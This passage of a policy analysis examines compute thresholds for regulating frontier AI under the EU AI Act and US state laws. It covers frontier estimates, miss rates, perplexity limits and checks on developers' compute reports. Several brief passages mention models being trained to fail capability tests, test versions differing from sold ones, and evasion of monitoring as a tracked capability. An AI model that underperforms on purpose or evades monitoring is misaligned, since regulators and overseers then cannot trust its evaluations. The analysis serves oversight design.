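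The frontier procedure could use the formula, with GPT-4o's 0.99 as the score to look up. Zhang and colleagues' pooled quantile curves put the attainable results at 10^24 FLOP at 0.56 on MMLU-Pro, 0.42 on GPQA and 0.54 on MATH Level 5. Even with a perfect HumanEval result, those figures give 0.80, below the cut-off. But by early 2025 the same researchers estimated a MATH result of 0.94 for models that need roughly that much compute. With that figure, 63% on HumanEval would be enough. This calculation is rough and proves little about GPT-4o itself, because the two studies' testing conditions differ and one model might not achieve all these results. It does show that an improvement in mathematics alone could bring the cut-off within reach at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

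### The Commission's review

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pushing in July 2025 for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The article also reported that experts including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. It had still not committed to a change in April 2026, when Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass the existing threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. The threshold was unchanged when enforcement began in August.

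The main forecast of how many models the thresholds will cover is Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

| Rule | Period | Median forecast | 90% range |
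|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | Total by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | Total by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | Each year, 2025–2028 | 14–16 | 6–35 |

The totals differ from the number of models the law would regulate. Some of the models counted will never be sold in the EU, and some came out before the duties began. Companies that modify someone else's model may also have duties, but the forecast doesn't count them. Kumar and Manning's data also leave out many smaller models. If other developers are getting record results with as little compute as Anthropic uses, the forecast for 10^26 may be too high.

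Erben and colleagues' forecast for 10^25 was even less certain. Across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, it ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

The number of models the law covers matters because regulators have few staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is nearly two people per model if the law covers 20 models, but one person for every four or five models if it covers 165.

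### A first filter or a poor proxy

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter and would also let it trigger precautions, provided the regulator can remove any that prove unnecessary. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, develops the same idea into a rule. The regulator sets the threshold just above the current generation of models, tests every model that passes it, and raises it again if the new generation turns out to be safe. Without a filter like this, the article argues, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, which only the largest companies could afford.

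Sara Hooker made the best-known objection in 2024, when she questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that this criticism overlooks the thresholds' purpose, since existing laws mostly use them to decide which models deserve a closer look. Their reply addresses her doubt about the proxy better than her warning about obsolescence. A crude filter is acceptable if it misses few of the models that matter, and McCandlish's figures suggest that a 10^26 threshold may already miss many of them.

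A related limit of the *Transformer* rule is that it doesn't cover smaller models that reach a dangerous capability a year or two after the first model does. The rule is designed to find that first model, on the assumption that it will be one of the largest, and the article deliberately leaves the later ones aside.

Critics and defenders have discussed several replacements or additions:

Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run would cover a fairly stable number of models each year. But the regulator would have to know how large that run was. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the MIT study's figure for GPT-4.5 would put it at 4 × 10^26. Erben and colleagues also worry that leading companies could time their disclosures to move the threshold, and that developers couldn't plan around a figure that depends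 on their rivals' training runs.

Capability tests measure what the law is concerned with, and a first round need not cost much. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest avoiding any benchmark that costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. This weakens the claim that dropping compute thresholds would ruin small developers, because cheap general tests could show which models need the expensive ones. But a developer can only test a model after at least some training, so these tests can't give a regulator advance notice.

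The revenue tests in California and New York already tie some duties to the developer's size. A rule based entirely on the developer could cover every advanced model from a leading company, including those that need little compute, and would not require estimating a frontier. But it would miss a dangerous model from a small company, and revenue is an even less direct sign of capability than compute.

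Compute thresholds work well alongside tests. A low threshold could require notification before training, and test results after training could decide which duties apply. The frontier estimate would then need to be accurate only to within a factor of several, because if the threshold were set too low, the developer of a harmless model would only have to file a form and spend a few days on testing.

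### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers use perplexity, a measure that lies between compute and capability, to compare models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity describes how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen, and its logarithm is the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures and proposed that companies agree on limits and not pass one until their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached a particular milestone.

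OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. This loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

Perplexity appeals to regulators because it already reflects better methods and data. If a developer finds a way to get the same base model from a third of the compute, regulators have to lower a compute threshold but can leave a limit on loss unchanged. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment that makes this point, noting that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from gains in compute efficiency.

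A frontier estimate can also go out of date faster than past trends suggest. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall of 0.05 would have taken more than two years at the old rate and takes less than four months at the new one. Larger training runs may account for some of the change, so it doesn't measure efficiency alone. But a regulator that had scheduled its reviews using the trend up to 2025 would have held them far too late.

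Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that includes reasoning training. Developers can change the figure by organising training or formatting the test differently. And a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

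Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models supports the first objection. The capability figures come from Anthropic's internal index.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule prohibiting models with a loss below 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on this index. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss ranged from 130 to 140 on the index. A compute threshold that counts only pre-training would also fail to account for these differences in capability.

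The companies' figures can't be compared with each other either, because each company measures loss on its own code, but the trends can. A regulator could make the figures comparable by having every developer test its base models on the same hidden text. The Rupture Brief points out that neither of OpenAI's essays on the subject provides for outside checks. Kaplan's reply does, with evaluators working inside the companies. Anthropic plans to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

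## Using the frontier to check thresholds and developers' reports

Once a threshold is in force, a regulator has to check it against each new batch of models. It can use the same scores and compute figures to check developers' reports of how much compute they used and, in the EU, their claims that a large model is not among the most capable. A frontier estimate helps with all three checks, but an estimate accurate enough for reviewing a threshold may be far too rough to justify accusing a company of a false report.

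### Misses and false alarms

A threshold fails when a model below it reaches the capability of concern, or when a model above it doesn't. The miss rate is the share of models below the threshold that reach the capability. The false alarm rate is the share above it that fall short. With a score of 50 as the capability of concern, the six invented models give these results:

| Threshold (more than) | Models covered | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
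|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | F | 1 of 5 (D) | 0 of 1 |
| 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP | D, E, F | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 (E) |
| 9 × 10^23 FLOP | B, C, D, E, F | 0 of 1 | 3 of 5 (B, C, E) |

A low miss rate can be misleading. If 95 weak fine-tuned models were added to the data, the miss rate at 10^25 FLOP would fall from 20% to 1%, but the threshold would still miss D. A regulator should therefore also publish the share of capable models that the threshold misses, which here is one of two regardless of how many weak models are in the data.

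Both rates also depend on how much computation the models may use while answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed existing threshold rules and found none that imposes a duty based on this computation. A model that scores 45 with one attempt per question and 55 with a hundred counts as a miss only when the test allows a hundred attempts, so the regulator has to state how much computation the test allows along with the rates.

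### When a refit calls for a new threshold

Suppose a regulator has fitted a 0.98 quantile curve, and developers then release 200 models trained with somewhat less compute than the threshold. About four should score above the curve. If 12 do, coverage is 94% and the coverage error is −4 percentage points. If the models are independent, 12 or more would score above the curve by chance less than once in 1,000 times, and nine or more would do so about once in 50. Zhang and colleagues treat systematic undercoverage as a sign that a new method has raised the attainable score, and would refit the curve. Twelve versions of a single base model would be much weaker evidence than 12 models trained separately.

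Coverage error shows that the curve is too low, but the threshold may still be adequate. To check, the regulator has to refit the curve and find the compute at which it now reaches the score of concern. If the invented frontier rises by 6 points, it reaches 50 at 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 6.8 × 10^24. A threshold set at the old figure is then about three times too high, but one set at a quarter of that figure to allow for error is still low enough.

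Overcoverage deserves less attention. If none of the 200 new models scores above the curve, developers may have released weak models. The older methods still exist, so this is no reason to raise the threshold.

### What published scores show near 10^25 FLOP

Published results include examples of both errors at the EU's threshold. The scores below are for GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, and the tests may not have been run the same way.

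| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10^24 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed, probably above 10^25 | 48% |

If the score of concern were 60%, the threshold would miss the first two models and falsely flag GPT-4o. These cases show that both kinds of error happen, but not how often.

The false alarm rate can't be estimated from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP either. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to find candidate language models, so it was less likely to find large models with poor scores. Only nine of the 33 models have high-precision compute estimates. Even if those nine were a random sample and all of them reached the capability of concern, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence.

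A frontier based on general benchmarks can also leave out a risky model that a compute threshold misses. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should designate ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP, because it could help with some stages of developing a biological weapon. ESM3 would not appear in a frontier based on MMLU-Pro because it works with proteins. However, the Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, and a protein model may not fit the Commission's indicative criterion for such models.

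### How closely a score fixes compute

A regulator might hope to verify a developer's reported compute by working backwards from the model's score. The 41-fold range that Mertens and colleagues found in the efficiency of individual models shows how imprecise this is:

1. The base-10 logarithm of 41 is 1.61, so the 10th and 90th percentiles are 1.61 orders of magnitude apart.
2. In a normal distribution, those percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart. If log efficiency is normally distributed, its standard deviation is 1.61/2.56, or 0.63 orders of magnitude.
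3. 95% of models lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, which is 1.23 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 17.

A model whose score is typical of models trained with 10^25 FLOP could have used between 6 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. That range includes both the European and the American thresholds.

Some of the 41-fold range comes from errors in the recorded compute. Removing errors typical of Epoch AI's "confident" records would reduce the factor from 17 to about 12. But the factor rises to 54 on MATH Level 5, where the range is 186-fold. Scores rise more slowly with compute among large models, and at that flatter slope the same spread in scores would give a factor of about 120.

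Epoch AI's own estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If those errors are also normally distributed on a log scale, that corresponds to a 95% margin of about a factor of 7 either way.

### Why an outlier is only a reason to ask

Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. If a regulator questioned every developer whose model looked at least ten times as efficient as expected, about 5.6% of honestly reported models would meet that test, given a standard deviation of 0.63. If one developer in 100 reported a tenth of its true compute, a thousand reports would include 10 false ones. About five of those would meet the test, along with 55 honest ones, so only one flagged developer in 12 would have reported falsely.

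Questioning a developer about an outlying result is useful even if its report is honest. The developer may have used better methods or a strong teacher model, and the regulator would want to know about either. The developer may also have trained the model on the test questions, which a retest with new ones could reveal.

The accounting rules can also produce outliers. The European Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train a teacher model. They also exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, but include it when the data are private, even for samples the developer discards. Two developers could therefore train on the same synthetic data and lawfully report different totals.

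An ordinary efficiency score doesn't show that a developer reported its compute accurately. A model five times less efficient than average would look normal if its developer reported only a fifth of the compute it used. The 41-fold range also wouldn't reveal a company that always understated its compute by the same factor, because it compares each model's efficiency with its own developer's average, which would be inflated by that factor too.

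### Chip and energy records

Records of the training run are much more precise than scores.

| Evidence | Precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | A factor of about 17 either way | Confuses efficiency with false reporting |
| Chip-hours, with utilisation assumed to be 30–50% | A 1.7-fold range | Developers can split the work between sites |
| Chip-hours compared with parameters and tokens | The two estimates agree within a factor of 2 | The developer supplies all the figures |
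| Energy used by a site that trains one model | A 2.5-fold range in the example below | Most sites do other work too |

Under the Commission's guidelines, estimates of training compute should be accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the chip-based and parameter-based estimates as evidence of non-compliance. A tenfold gap between reported compute and the compute implied by a model's score would be much weaker evidence, because gaps that large occur regularly even when developers report honestly.

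*Thomson* (2026), a paper on two language models, shows how much the assumed utilisation can change a compute estimate. It applies the Commission's formula to about 88,000 chip-hours. Using utilisation measured separately for each stage of training, it gets 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, 2.2 times what a uniform 30% would give. The measured figure for one stage was 85%, far above the usual range, and a regulator would want to know whether it means the share of peak speed or just the share of time the chips were busy. Either way, the total would be well below 10^25 FLOP, since even 100% utilisation would give 7.1 × 10^23. Complete chip-hour records can therefore show that a developer is below the threshold even when utilisation is disputed.

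Estimating compute from energy use adds another uncertain step. Suppose a site with H100 chips used 10 gigawatt-hours to train a model, and each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, drew between 1 and 1.5 kilowatts. That is 6.7 to 10 million chip-hours. At 30% to 50% utilisation, training took between 7 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the regulator still couldn't tell whether the model was above the EU threshold.

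Independent records would be better than the developer's own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates cloud companies' billing data as usable now, though it doesn't cover developers who own their chips. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's activity with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Power monitoring has no published false positive rate. Meters built into the chips would need 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years to become widespread. Erben and colleagues report that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which is a further obstacle for the EU.

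### Contesting the EU's presumption

A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP of training compute can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It can do this mainly by showing that the model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models. The guidelines put the burden of proof on the provider, and its arguments must be strong enough to call the presumption of systemic risk "manifestly" into question. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. Providers should submit benchmark results or, if training isn't finished, forecasts. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

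The law compares the provider's model with the leading models, whatever their compute. On the invented frontier 40 + 12(z − 24), where z is log compute, the best attainable score is about 56 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and 72 at 5 × 10^26. Two providers might contest the presumption, each with a model that scores 56 when the leading models score 72. The first model was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the second with 5 × 10^26. Both are 16 points behind the leading models, but the first is already about as good as current methods allow at its compute. The second is 16 points below the best score attainable with its compute, so weak testing or unfinished training is a more likely explanation for its score. The Commission should therefore ask for more evidence about the second model.

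The gap also has to be larger than chance could explain. On the four-benchmark formula from Hobbhahn and colleagues, an invented model scored 0.87 against a cut-off of 0.99. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions and HumanEval 164, so luck in the choice of questions alone gives that score a standard error of about 0.13. The invented model's gap is 0.12, but the Commission would need a gap of about 0.22 to be 95% confident that a model is below the cut-off, and more if the reference model's score is also uncertain.

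Weak testing can produce a much larger gap than chance can. A provider that tested a model like GPT-4o just before giving it the kind of reasoning training that probably produced o1 could honestly report a 29-point shortfall on GPQA Diamond that the training would soon remove. Forecasts based on earlier base models have the same problem. Leaving out tools, limiting the length of answers or using a poor prompt also lowers the result. A provider could also train the model to fail the tests, or submit a different version from the one it sells.

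A model trained to refuse questions about dangerous biology will score badly on them, but the Commission doesn't accept safety measures as grounds for exclusion. A fair test would therefore use a version of the model without that training.

A high score on new questions shows that a model can answer them, but a model that scores low may score higher when tested another way. The Commission should therefore test the model in several ways itself, which it has had the power to do since August 2026, and use the highest result. If the Commission accepts the provider's case, the guidelines require a new notification when the facts change substantially. Reasoning training that raises scores by 29 points should count as such a change.

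### The data a regulator would need

To calculate a miss rate, a regulator needs data on models below the threshold, whose developers have the fewest duties. The AI Act makes some of this data available by requiring providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and energy use and give this information to the AI Office on request. The Commission must keep trade secrets confidential. Models released under open-source licences are exempt under certain conditions, unless they pose systemic risk, but many open developers publish their parameter and token counts anyway. California and New York have no comparable source, because their frontier-model rules don't apply below 10^26 operations.

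The regulator would need a single rule for counting compute and common tests with new questions, as an SFA study does. To count compute itself, it would need records that give the chip-hours, measured utilisation, active parameters and tokens for each stage of training. The records should also name the model that supplied any synthetic data, even when the legal total excludes the compute used to generate it.

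The regulator should test a random sample of the models below the threshold. If it tested only those that had already attracted attention, it would overestimate the miss rate.

The law's definition of a model is too coarse for tracking release dates and model families. The Commission treats everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run as the same model throughout its life. If o1 was built on GPT-4o, the two would be one model, despite the 29-point difference. An analyst estimating the frontier needs a separate record for each tested version, with its release date. Each record also needs a link to the base model, so that 50 versions don't count as 50 independent cases.

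Some false reports will be impossible to detect from data alone, but an engineer who has seen the training logs can settle a question that a 17-fold range leaves open. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the AI Office now has a confidential whistleblowing channel for people who work with AI providers. The office also takes complaints from the public and from companies that build on others' models.

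### When scores and compute have legal effect

Developers have so far wanted high scores for publicity. If an unusually high score leads to an investigation, a developer that underreports its compute will want a low score. At the slope Mertens and colleagues estimated, a model whose developer reports a tenth of the true compute would appear to score 0.79 logits higher than expected for its reported compute. The developer could hide this by letting its score on the regulator's test fall from 70% to 51%. The regulator could catch this by comparing the official result with the scores in the company's advertising and by testing the version that customers use.

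A threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. The Commission's 30% margin makes this easier, since a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. A cluster of reports just below 10^25 would be a warning sign, but many of them could be accurate, because using less compute to avoid a duty is legal. Developers can then seek capability in other ways, and *Beyond Training* cites four: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and spending more compute when the model answers. If skilled developers concentrate on models just below the threshold, the threshold itself will raise the miss rate.

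False figures would also distort the next frontier estimate. If the developers of the best models all reported a third of their true compute, the frontier would appear 5.7 points too high at every level of compute. The regulator would conclude that reaching a dangerous score takes a third as much compute as it really does, and might lower the threshold to match, which would burden developers who had reported honestly. Deliberately poor test results would make the frontier appear too low and lead to a threshold that is too high.

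As a safeguard, the regulator could fit the frontier only to models whose compute and scores it has verified. Each year it could choose some of these models at random from both sides of the threshold, check their chip records, and retest them in full. A few dozen audited models would be too few to estimate a 98th percentile, but enough to show whether unaudited developers report systematically lower compute for the same scores.
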